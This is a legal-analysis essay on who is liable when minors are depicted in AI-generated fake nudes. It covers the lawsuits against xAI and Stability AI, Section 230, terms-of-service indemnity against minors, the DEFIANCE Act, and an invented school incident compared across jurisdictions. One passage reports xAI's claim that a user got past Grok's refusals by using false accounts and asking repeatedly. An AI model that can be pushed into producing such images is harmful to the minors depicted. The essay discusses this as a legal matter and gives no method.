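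The suit filed on March 16 matters more to schools because it is about minors. Its first plaintiffs were three girls from Tennessee, two of them still under 18. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them learned from an anonymous message in December 2025 that someone was distributing sexual images of her. The girls' lawyers say the user took some photos from social media, made the images with an app on his phone and traded them for sexual images of other minors. The police have arrested him.

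Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) makes 13 claims. Three rely on Masha's Law and accuse xAI itself of producing, distributing and possessing child pornography. The production claim uses a provision written for altered pictures of identifiable minors, so the girls don't need to argue that an invented body counts. Another claim accuses xAI of profiting from sex trafficking. The rest are state-law claims, including defective design, negligence and public nuisance.

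The lawyers expect the class to include thousands of minors, and if it wins, 2,000 members with $150,000 each would receive $300 million. But the girls must show that xAI acted "knowingly". They argue that the company knew its model could produce such images and released it anyway. xAI can reply that knowing some users will commit crimes is different from knowing about a particular picture that no employee saw. The negligence and design claims require much less knowledge, but the girls would then have to prove their losses.

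The lawyers expanded the suit on July 14, adding two plaintiffs whom Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes. One is a woman in her twenties from Wyoming, whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from one photo taken when she was about 11. The other, from Wisconsin, was 14 in a graduation photo that a classmate's adult relative allegedly altered. No report seems to give the Tennessee user's age, so the suit may not involve any young users.

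The Wyoming woman has the best evidence of what xAI knew. She alleges that the company reported the stepfather to the national clearing house in February, but sent only the original photo, left out his internet address and ignored investigators who asked for it. If this is true, xAI at least had the means to identify one offender, but that would not prove it knew about the thousands of pictures he had already made.

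The expansion also brought in Stability AI, which developed the Stable Diffusion image generator. In March the Tennessee girls had traced their pictures to xAI's technology, which they said xAI licensed to other apps. They now allege the app relied on Stability AI's tools. Both could be true if the app used more than one model, but the change shows how hard it is for a victim to learn whose model made a picture, even after an arrest.

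Stability AI publishes its models' weights, so it cannot see what users request. The girls' case therefore concerns its decisions before release. They say it filtered sexual content from the training data for one version, then dropped the restrictions in the next after losing popularity. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a priority "categorically wrong". If the girls can prove their account, it would be good evidence that a safer design was possible, which is often the hardest part of a defective design claim. They would still have to link the later version to the pictures of them.

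xAI faces other suits:

| Suit | Who sued | Main complaint | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, January 2026 | Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk | Dangerous design and public nuisance | xAI countersued in Texas and asked the court in August to keep that case going |
| London, June 2026 | Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament | Breach of data protection and privacy law | xAI filed its defence in November |
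| California, August 2026 | A survivor of child sexual abuse | Training Grok on abuse images | Proposed class action filed |

Fortune (2026) and Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* describe the St. Clair litigation, and Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes the August suit. Asato also wants an order to stop Grok from making sexualised images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). xAI denies liability, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Section 230 does not apply in England, so an English judge could decide what xAI owes her before American judges decide whether anyone in the United States can sue.

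### Whether Section 230 covers a picture the company's model made

*Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) describes the open question as whether a generative model creates content or merely hosts other people's. The answer depends largely on the statute's definition of an "information content provider" as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material. A picture can therefore have two providers, and the statute does not protect a company that is one of them for that picture.

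Liability is easier to decide when a company has only hosted images, as Apple did, and not made them. In July 2026 a judge cited Section 230 in dismissing a suit against Apple over CSAM that users had stored on iCloud, according to The American Bazaar's *Court dismisses lawsuit against Apple* (2026).

The Tennessee girls argue that the image is "the model's own creation" because a user who types a request controls none of the steps that turn it into a picture. St. Clair's lawyers make the same argument, according to The Verge. xAI will probably respond as it does in its suit against a user, where it calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). That wording resembles the leading precedent, Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008). In that case, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind California's federal courts,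 held that a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes content unlawful, but not if it merely provides neutral tools that users misuse.

The precedent probably favours the girls. When a boy uploads a clothed photo of a classmate, the only unlawful thing he supplies is the instruction. The model generates the naked body that makes the picture illegal. xAI can fairly reply that the boy chose the illegality, since the same model would have produced a lawful picture if he had asked for one. But this shows only that he was also responsible, and a company loses Section 230 protection if it is responsible even "in part" for the content. During argument in Gonzalez v. Google (2023), Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, though the Supreme Court did not rule on the point.

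xAI's free speech challenge to Minnesota's ban adds an awkward complication. The more a company treats its model's pictures as its own expression, the harder it is to attribute them entirely to users.

If the girls lost on this point, some of their claims could still survive. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed, because their claim was about the product's design rather than anything a user had published. Congress also exempted some civil trafficking claims from Section 230 in 2018, which may explain why the girls' lawyers included one. That exemption is narrow because the company's own conduct must amount to trafficking, and it is hard to argue that a faked picture is a commercial sex act. Courts have generally refused to exempt civil claims under Masha's Law from Section 230, so a ruling for xAI could eliminate the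 $150,000 awards.

A ruling against xAI would not by itself make it liable either. The girls would still have to prove knowledge or negligence, and xAI could blame the criminal who used its tool. That argument usually fails in negligence law if the crime was foreseeable, and xAI would have difficulty arguing that it had not foreseen this one after January 2026.

Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, said early on that the March case could test Section 230. But AI Law Wiki's *Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026) listed no response from xAI that spring, and there seems to be no later report of a motion or ruling on Section 230.

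### xAI's demand that a user pay its victims' damages

On the day the girls' lawyers expanded their suit, xAI sued one of its users in Texas. He is 67 and also faces criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports that he allegedly uploaded ordinary photos of many adults and minors between December 2025 and February 2026. xAI accuses him of opening accounts under false names and misleading Grok after it refused his requests. The company wants damages and to ban him permanently from its platform, according to The Next Web.

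xAI also wants the user to cover any money his victims win from the company. It relies on an indemnity clause in its terms of service, in which users promise to repay the company for losses they cause. If a girl won $150,000 from xAI, the company would pay her and then claim that amount from him, probably with its legal costs. Her right to payment would not change, and if he had no money, xAI would bear the loss.

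Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) calls the suit one of the first of its kind. If xAI's account is true, it has a reasonable case against the user, since someone who lies repeatedly to get around a safeguard deserves more blame than the company that built it. But the suit does not show that the safeguards were adequate, because by xAI's own account a persistent user could defeat them by asking again.

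xAI might also find it easier to use the clause to recover the costs of a case it won than the damages from one it lost. To win under Masha's Law, a victim must show that xAI itself knowingly broke the law, and courts are reluctant to let anyone pass the cost of deliberate wrongdoing to someone else. Texas law lets a party pass on the cost of its own negligence only if the clause does so expressly and conspicuously.

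xAI must also prove that the user agreed to the indemnity clause. In August a California judge ruled in an unrelated privacy case that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That case concerned a clause about where users can sue, but a user who lacked fair notice can make the same objection to the indemnity clause.

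### Whether the clause could bind a 14-year-old

No court appears to have decided whether an AI company can enforce such a clause against a minor. The general rule in most American states is against it, because people under 18 can cancel most contracts, either before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Courts make an exception for necessities such as food and medical care, but an image generator is not a necessity. The rule is meant to let minors out of bad bargains, such as a promise to repay a company for unlimited damages in return for a free app.

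xAI could point to E.K.D. v. Facebook (2012), in which a federal court in Illinois held teenagers to Facebook's clause on where to sue. They had kept using the site, and the judge would not let them keep its benefits while rejecting its terms. A boy who made a fake nude could answer that he has stopped using Grok, or that xAI closed his account. A clause that decides which court hears a case also costs a teenager far less than one that might bankrupt him.

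Lying about his age would weaken a minor's position. Some states then hold him to the contract, while others still let him cancel it but may allow the company to sue him for deceit. His parents are normally not parties to the contract unless they agreed to it themselves, and a box he ticked to confirm their permission is poor evidence that they did. If he used another company's app that ran on xAI's model, he may never have accepted xAI's terms.

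Cancelling the contract would stop xAI from using the terms he accepted at sign-up to shift the entire cost to him. He could still be liable to the girl, because minors are liable for injuries they cause deliberately. xAI might also still have claims against him, since a court may divide damages by fault regardless of the contract.

Even an unenforceable clause can do harm. A family that receives a letter demanding repayment may settle without learning that the boy could cancel the contract. The threat also discourages him from telling the girl which tool he used, since her suit against the company could lead to a claim against him. xAI and its competitors should exempt minors from these clauses, and they would lose little by doing so because a 14-year-old could rarely pay.

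### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in Congress, would give victims of AI-generated sexual images a clearer right to sue. The Senate passed it unanimously on January 13, 2026, during the uproar over Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). An earlier version passed the Senate in 2024 but died in the House. The current House version had not moved beyond introduction by late August, according to PRIA's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, and the bill does not appear to have become law since.

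The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), would rewrite the 2022 statute on intimate images so that it expressly covers realistic fakes, even if the maker labels them as fake. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly:

- made or kept a fake intending to disclose it;
- disclosed it;
- asked for it and received it;
- made it, even without meaning to share it, if harm to her was at least reasonably likely.

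In each case, the defendant must have known that she did not consent or recklessly ignored that possibility. In the last case, the defendant must also have known about the harm or recklessly ignored the possibility of it.

She could choose between her actual damages, including the defendant's profits, and a fixed $150,000, which rises to $250,000 if the conduct is connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. She could also ask for punitive damages and an order to delete the picture. She would have ten years from discovering the violation or turning 18, whichever is later, so a girl who learned of a fake at 14 could sue until she was 28. She could not collect under both this Act and Masha's Law from the same person for the same picture and conduct.

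The bill would fix the main weaknesses in the New Jersey girl's suit against her classmate, because she would not need to show that the picture was pornographic or that the body was hers. It would also be severe on young users, because it makes no exception for minors. A boy who faked a nude to humiliate a classmate could owe the $250,000 set for harassment. A pupil who asked a friend to send him the picture could owe $150,000, while one who received it in a group chat without asking would owe nothing unless he passed it on. The court would have no express power to reduce the fixed sum for a 14-year-old defendant, and Congress should add one.

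The bill would help less against companies. The operator of a site that advertises that it can undress anyone could be liable as a producer, because the operator recklessly ignores whether people consent. The maker of a general-purpose image generator would argue that it did not knowingly produce a picture that only its software had handled. The bill also leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a court would still have to decide whether the company or the user had created the picture.

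## One school incident under each set of rules

The cases and laws described so far are hard to compare because the facts differ each time, so this section applies each set of rules to one invented incident. In December 2026, a 14-year-old boy uses a nudification app from an app store to make realistic fake nudes of three girls in his class. The app runs on its maker's servers. The boy sends the pictures to a group chat with 30 other pupils to make fun of the girls. A 15-year-old in the chat posts one of the pictures on a public social media account. One girl's mother asks the social network to take the post down.

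### What each person and company owes

The table assumes that prosecutors can prove these facts and that the girls sue. "Platform" means the social network where the public post appeared, and "parents" means the parents of the 14-year-old.

| Rules | 14-year-old who made the images | 15-year-old who posted one | Tool maker | Platform | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Juvenile court, possibly on felony charges; damages | Juvenile court for sharing the image; damages for the harm his post caused | No specific duty; damages if the girls prove negligence or a defective product | Probably nothing, because of Section 230 | At most $2,500 for all three girls, unless at fault themselves |
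| Minnesota | Juvenile court for sharing a sexual deepfake; damages | The same | Up to three times each girl's losses, punitive damages and up to $500,000 per use, if the ban survives xAI's appeal | Nothing for the post; possible penalties if it advertised the tool | Up to $1,000, unless at fault themselves |
| US federal law | Take It Down Act offence, though a federal case is unlikely; $150,000 to each girl if the images count as child pornography | The same, for the one girl in his post | No duty to block the images; $150,000 to each girl if it knowingly broke child pornography law | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request; up to $53,088 per violation, paid to the government | Nothing |
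| Spain and the EU ban | Supervised probation or another juvenile measure; damages; perhaps a data protection fine | The same | Withdrawal from the market; a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover; damages under national law | Prompt removal once it knows the image is illegal | All the damages, jointly with their son, unless a judge reduces them |
| England | Youth court or a caution, for making and distributing indecent images of children | Youth court or a caution, for sharing the image | Up to three years in prison for supplying the tool, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse | A system that removes reported images within 48 hours; fines for failures | Usually any compensation the youth court orders, up to £5,000 per offence |

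The 15-year-old did not use the app, but he faces nearly as much legal trouble as the boy who did. In England, the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* makes it an offence to share a picture that "appears to show" someone in an intimate state without her consent, whoever made it. That is fair, because he publicly posted a picture that 31 pupils could see. He is also easier to charge under the Take It Down Act, since a public post clearly counts as publication, while sharing in a group chat only probably does.

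The tool maker's liability varies most. In Minnesota, it could face $1.5 million in penalties for three pictures, while Pennsylvania has no law aimed at tool makers. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would have made it a crime for users to nudify a picture of another person, but it does not appear to have passed.

The amounts parents owe differ almost as widely. The Pennsylvania parents owe less than $1,000 for each girl, while the Spanish parents may owe all the damages. The preamble to BOE's *Ley Orgánica 5/2000* (2000), Spain's juvenile responsibility law, calls this joint liability somewhat revolutionary. Under the law, an insurer that covers the family against the child's acts must pay the victims directly up to the policy limit, and can then try to recover the money.

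If the boy had been 13, the Spanish juvenile court could not have tried him. According to the preamble, legislators excluded children under 14 because they believed that these children's offences were generally insignificant, and that families and social services could deal with the few that caused alarm. They wrote this in 2000, before a 13-year-old could make fake nude images of half his class in an evening.

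### The same incident with a different tool

If the boy uses a general image generator instead, his liability and the 15-year-old's do not change much, because they depend on the pictures. The tool maker's liability does change, depending on how good its safeguards are. One company's generator might make fake nudes for anyone who asks, while another's might refuse nearly all such requests but fail this time.

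Minnesota's ban treats the two companies alike, and each faces up to $1.5 million. Under the EU ban, the careless company is in breach, while the careful one can defend itself with its test results. A Pennsylvania jury deciding a negligence claim would also compare the companies' safeguards. In England, the careful company is probably safe from prosecution and the careless one may not be. However, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes the nudification offence as a ban on "nudification tools", which suggests that the two ministers did not have general-purpose generators in mind.

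An open model makes things harder for the girls. If the boy downloads a version that a stranger has altered to make sexual images and runs it on his own computer, no company receives his request or keeps a record of it.

"The tool maker" could now mean the original developer, the stranger or the website that hosts the altered version. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, write that people have altered open models to make tens of thousands of variants designed to produce such images. They also point out that several American states make it a crime to create a fake intimate image but don't clearly define who in the supply chain counts as its creator.

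The stranger deserves the most blame after the boy and has probably committed an offence in England by adapting the model, but he may be impossible to find. The original developer is liable in Minnesota only if it still "owns or controls" the model, and in the EU mainly for safeguards it left out before release. The host is the easiest to find, but English law protects it until it knows what it is hosting, and the EU ban may not treat it as a provider. The two teenagers may therefore be the only people the girls can sue.

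### Fault, foreseeability and the cheapest way to prevent the harm

Courts usually divide liability by how much each party is at fault. The boy is most at fault because he chose the girls and meant to humiliate them. The maker of a nudification app is nearly as much so because it built a product for doing this to people, though it did not choose these girls. A platform that removes a picture a day late is much less at fault.

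A company is normally negligent only if a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm. A nudification company can hardly claim that it didn't foresee fake nudes, and after the Grok episode the maker of a general-purpose image generator would struggle to claim that too. But foreseeability alone is too broad a test. The school that put a team photo on its website could also have foreseen that someone might misuse it, yet few people would say the school should pay damages. Courts therefore also ask what precautions were reasonable.

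In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. It can do this by making the party who could prevent the harm most cheaply pay for it, regardless of moral blame, since that party then has a reason to take precautions.

Invented figures show why this often points to companies. Suppose a check on uploaded photos costs a tool maker $100,000 a year and stops 2,000 fake nudes, or $50 for each. Suppose parents can reliably stop a teenager from making one by supervising his phone for five hours a year, and their time is worth $20 an hour. Parents cannot know in advance which teenagers would do it, so if 2% would, 50 families must each give up $100 worth of time to stop one boy, a total of $5,000. The company can act at a lower cost because it sees the request, whereas most parents would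 be supervising children who would never make a fake nude.

Closing is the least burdensome precaution for a nudification site, since the lost sales hurt only its owner. When a general-purpose image generator uses a filter, the lawful pictures it blocks must be counted as part of the burden of prevention.

Taken literally, Calabresi's test makes the boy liable, because he could have prevented everything at no cost by leaving the girls alone. But liability prevents harm only if the person facing it thinks about it beforehand and changes course, which a 14-year-old may not do. An anonymous company abroad may not do so either, because it never expects to pay.

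Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind AI-generated sexual images into 11 categories, including training datasets, app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. In the invented incident, the app store is probably the party within a court's reach that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It has a known address, reviews the apps it lists and can remove an app for every customer at once. The table has no column for the app store because none of the five sets of rules clearly requires it to pay the girls.

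Removing one app does little if an identical one replaces it. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many members moved to a dedicated site, according to Ding and colleagues. Teenagers looking for an easy app are probably less persistent than those members, so a store ban might work better on them. But a duty on one store would achieve much less than a duty on all stores, search engines and payment firms.

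### How much blame a 14-year-old deserves

Negligence law sets a lower standard of care for children than for adults. In the English case of Mullin v Richards (1998), two 15-year-old girls were fencing with plastic rulers when a ruler broke and a fragment blinded one girl in one eye. The Court of Appeal asked what an ordinary 15-year-old would have foreseen, and held that the other girl was not negligent. American courts generally compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Pennsylvania courts also presume that children between 7 and 14 cannot be negligent, although the other side can prove otherwise. They presume the opposite for children over 14.

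These rules give the boy in the invented incident limited help because he acted deliberately. A child who intends to hurt or humiliate someone is usually liable for it. The lower standard would matter more to a boy who accidentally sent a picture to the wrong chat, as one of the Lancaster boys apparently did.

The psychologists Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game, some alone and some with two peers watching. An audience more than doubled the risks that 13- to 16-year-olds took, but made no difference to adults over 24. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Reasoning in calm conditions reached adult levels at about 16, while self-control and resistance to peer pressure were still improving after 18. In Roper v. Simmons (2005), the US Supreme Court gave similar reasons for banning the death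 penalty for crimes committed before 18.

A 14-year-old boy who posts a fake nude in a class chat does so in front of his classmates, the kind of audience that made teenagers reckless in the experiment. On average, 14-year-olds also can't yet reason like adults, even when calm. The research supports treating him as less blameworthy than a 30-year-old man who did the same thing.

It does not support treating him as blameless. The driving game had no victim, and averages cannot show how mature a particular boy is. Most 14-year-olds never fake a nude of anyone, though they have the same kind of brain. The impulsiveness argument also fits one reckless message much better than it fits the Lancaster case, which went on for months.

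Ignorance of the law also explains little, since only a fifth of the teenagers in Thorn's survey thought such images were legal. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, gives two other reasons why a child might misjudge the harm. Actions on a screen can seem less real than those done face to face, and a child may assume that an app is legal because an app store lists it or a social network advertises it. The second reason is as much a criticism of the companies as an excuse for the boy.

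### Who pays a $300,000 loss

Suppose the three girls' losses come to $300,000, including therapy and distress. A jury puts 50% of the fault on the boy, 40% on the tool maker and 10% on the platform, and the boy can pay $5,000. These figures are invented, and they leave out the 15-year-old for simplicity.

The amount the girls receive depends on who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay. If each defendant owes only its own share, the girls bear that risk. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole sum from any defendant, which must then try to recover the amount above its own share from the others.

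| | Each pays only its share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can be reached | $155,000 (boy $5,000, tool maker $120,000, platform $30,000) | $300,000 (boy $5,000, the two companies $295,000) |
| Tool maker cannot be reached | $35,000 (boy $5,000, platform $30,000) | $300,000 (boy $5,000, platform $295,000) |
| Tool maker cannot be reached and the platform is immune | $5,000 | $5,000 |

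In the first row, the boy's share is $150,000, which is $145,000 more than he can pay. If the companies divide that shortfall in proportion to their own fault, the tool maker pays $236,000 in total and the platform $59,000.

In the United States, the last row is the most realistic when an anonymous foreign company made the tool, since Section 230 probably protects the platform. Each girl in that row gets about $1,700 under either rule. Joint and several liability helps victims only if at least one defendant is liable and able to pay.

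American states have mostly moved away from full joint and several liability. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Comparative negligence*, part of which lawyers call the Fair Share Act, normally limits each defendant to its own share. A defendant owes the whole sum if it bears at least 60% of the liability or committed an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong). The boy therefore owes all $300,000, but this does little to help the girls. The tool maker owes only its $120,000 share.

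The 60% threshold makes the jury's rough percentages of fault very important. At 59%, the tool maker would owe $177,000, but at 60% it could have to pay the whole $300,000. The exception for deliberate wrongs may matter even more. The girls could argue that a company selling fake nudes intends the invasion of privacy as much as its customers do, and so should owe the full amount. They could not make that argument against the maker of a general-purpose image generator whose filter failed.

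Under the Pennsylvania formula, the platform could owe more if the girls never find out who made the tool. The statute divides liability among the defendants and anyone who has settled with the victims, so it appears to leave out an unidentified company. If the jury still thought the boy five times as blameworthy as the platform, the platform would owe a sixth of the loss, or $50,000 instead of $30,000, which would give it a good reason to help identify the tool maker.

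The girls might avoid these limits. In Spencer v. Johnson (2021), a Pennsylvania appeals court suggested that the Fair Share Act applies only when the injured person was also partly at fault. The girls did nothing wrong, so on this reading they could collect all $300,000 from either company. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney warns in its commentary *A Fair Interpretation?* that this reading threatens nearly a decade of settled interpretation. Farrell (2024) tells defence lawyers in *Reshaping Applicability of The Pennsylvania Fair Share Act* that it may increase what their clients owe. The state's Supreme Court does not seem to have settled the question.

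Minnesota's rules also lead to $155,000, but for different reasons. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Apportionment of Damages*, a defendant owes the whole award if its fault is greater than 50%, if it committed an intentional tort, or if it joined others in a common scheme. The tool maker's 40% share of fault is below that threshold. The statute also lets a judge reallocate money that one party cannot pay, which appears to make the companies cover the boy's shortfall.

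The Minnesota Supreme Court ruled out that possibility in 2014. A woman injured in her wheelchair had sued only the Diocese of St. Cloud, and the jury divided the fault equally between the diocese and her husband, who was pushing her. Nilan Johnson's *Minnesota Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Allocation of Liability* explains the conflict between two parts of the statute that the court had to resolve. The court held that a defendant who owes only its own share does not have to cover anyone else's.

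Minnesota has a separate rule for products, under which other companies in the chain of manufacture and distribution cover what one of them cannot pay. If a court treated the app as a product, the app store or the developer of the underlying model might have to pay the tool maker's unpaid $120,000. The social network would be outside that chain. It is uncertain whether the rule still applies, after the 2014 decision, to a company that owes only its own share, but it is the closest American law comes to making the tool's suppliers pay one another's unpaid shares.

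When several people cause the same harm, English courts start from joint and several liability and let whoever pays recover a fair contribution from the others. Spanish civil courts usually reach a similar result if they cannot determine how much of the harm each party caused. In Spain, the girls could also claim against the boy's parents and their insurer, so they could recover the full sum from a family with enough insurance even if neither company was held liable.

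Critics of joint and several liability object to results like the one in the second row of the table, where a platform with 10% of the fault pays over 98% of the loss. In 2011, a witness complained to the Pennsylvania General Assembly that a defendant only 1% at fault could end up paying everything. Supporters reply that someone has to bear the loss and the girls were not at fault, and that a company can insure itself and spread the cost over millions of users.

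That reply is convincing for a nudification company but less so for the platform in this incident, which did not cause the humiliation in the group chat. If the platform removed the public post late, it should pay in full for the harm caused by the delay, even if the boy cannot contribute, but not for any earlier harm. Courts can often divide the harm this way by asking what each defendant caused before they assign percentages.

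### Who should answer first

xAI puts the user first, as its suit against a customer shows. That customer was an adult, and the company has an obvious interest in blaming someone else. But some of the people Pfefferkorn interviewed took a similar view of minors. They rejected the idea that these are just "kids making bad decisions" and wanted prosecutions. One legislator or aide favoured criminal punishment because of what they saw as the adult nature of the crime.

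There are serious reasons to hold the user responsible. Only the user knows who the girl is and that she never agreed, and many victims want a finding against the person who humiliated them more than they want a change in a company's filters. Yet punishing one boy leaves the app available to the next, and most users are never caught. Pfefferkorn also found that lawmakers had rarely considered how their new penalties would apply to children. Some admitted they had not really had child offenders in mind and did not know the right response.

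The lawyers in the Tennessee girls' suit want to hold the companies behind the tools responsible. One of them, Vanessa Baehr-Jones, says Stability AI "deliberately chose growth over children's safety", according to Lieff Cabraser. Her claim is unproven, but the case for holding developers responsible does not depend on that one company, because any developer's decision affects all its customers, including the boys whom no parent, teacher or police officer will ever catch. Minnesota's legislators acted on the same reasoning, and MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes their ban as a shift away from penalising only individuals.

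As in Minnesota, a strict rule may mainly affect large firms while anonymous sites keep operating. That is a good reason to extend the rule to app stores and payment firms, but it should still cover tool makers, because teenagers mostly use whatever is easy to find.

The Take It Down Act, sponsored by Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, relies on removal by platforms. Unlike the other approaches, removal does not require the girl's mother to identify the boy, prove what he intended or find out which app he used. It would also be the fastest way to help the girl with the public post in the invented incident, because the platform can act within hours, while a lawsuit takes years.

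But 30 pupils had seen all three pictures before anyone could make a request. Ding and colleagues compare the present approach to whack-a-mole, because when one image, model or app comes down, another soon replaces it. They want lawmakers to see which parts of the supply chain a measure leaves untouched, though they do not oppose removal. In this incident, the boy could make another set of pictures the same evening.

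Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues Shelby Grossman and Sunny Liu would start with the school. Between June 2024 and February 2025 they interviewed 52 people, including police officers, platform staff, legislators and trainers who work with schools. They also obtained documents about incidents at five schools in four districts. They found that most schools were not discussing nudification apps with pupils and that teachers generally had no training in how to respond.

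Pfefferkorn recommends that states clarify when school staff must report a fake nude, and consider defining it as cyberbullying, since almost every state already requires schools to have a bullying policy. She is deeply sceptical of criminal penalties for minors and prefers behavioural help, such as the counselling or education that a few states now require for young or first-time offenders. The case for this is that a school can act the same day. It can separate the boy from the girls, support the girls and deal with the 30 pupils who saw the pictures, whom a court is unlikely to reach.

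Her evidence about schools is mostly indirect. The team found most of its interviewees through existing contacts, spoke to only one teacher and two victims, and could not get an interview with any school leaders. She acknowledges that lessons about the apps might prompt some pupils to try them, and calls for research on whether training works. Restorative conferences have been tested more thoroughly, but on other offences, and they probably reduce reoffending only slightly.

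Victims may also have good reason not to trust the school. Some of Pfefferkorn's interviewees thought schools failed to report incidents because they wanted to cover them up, and in Lancaster and Thibodaux the adults made things worse. A school-based response would therefore need a duty to report and someone outside the school to check what it does. Even then, the school could do nothing about the app, and it would not compensate the girls unless it was at fault.
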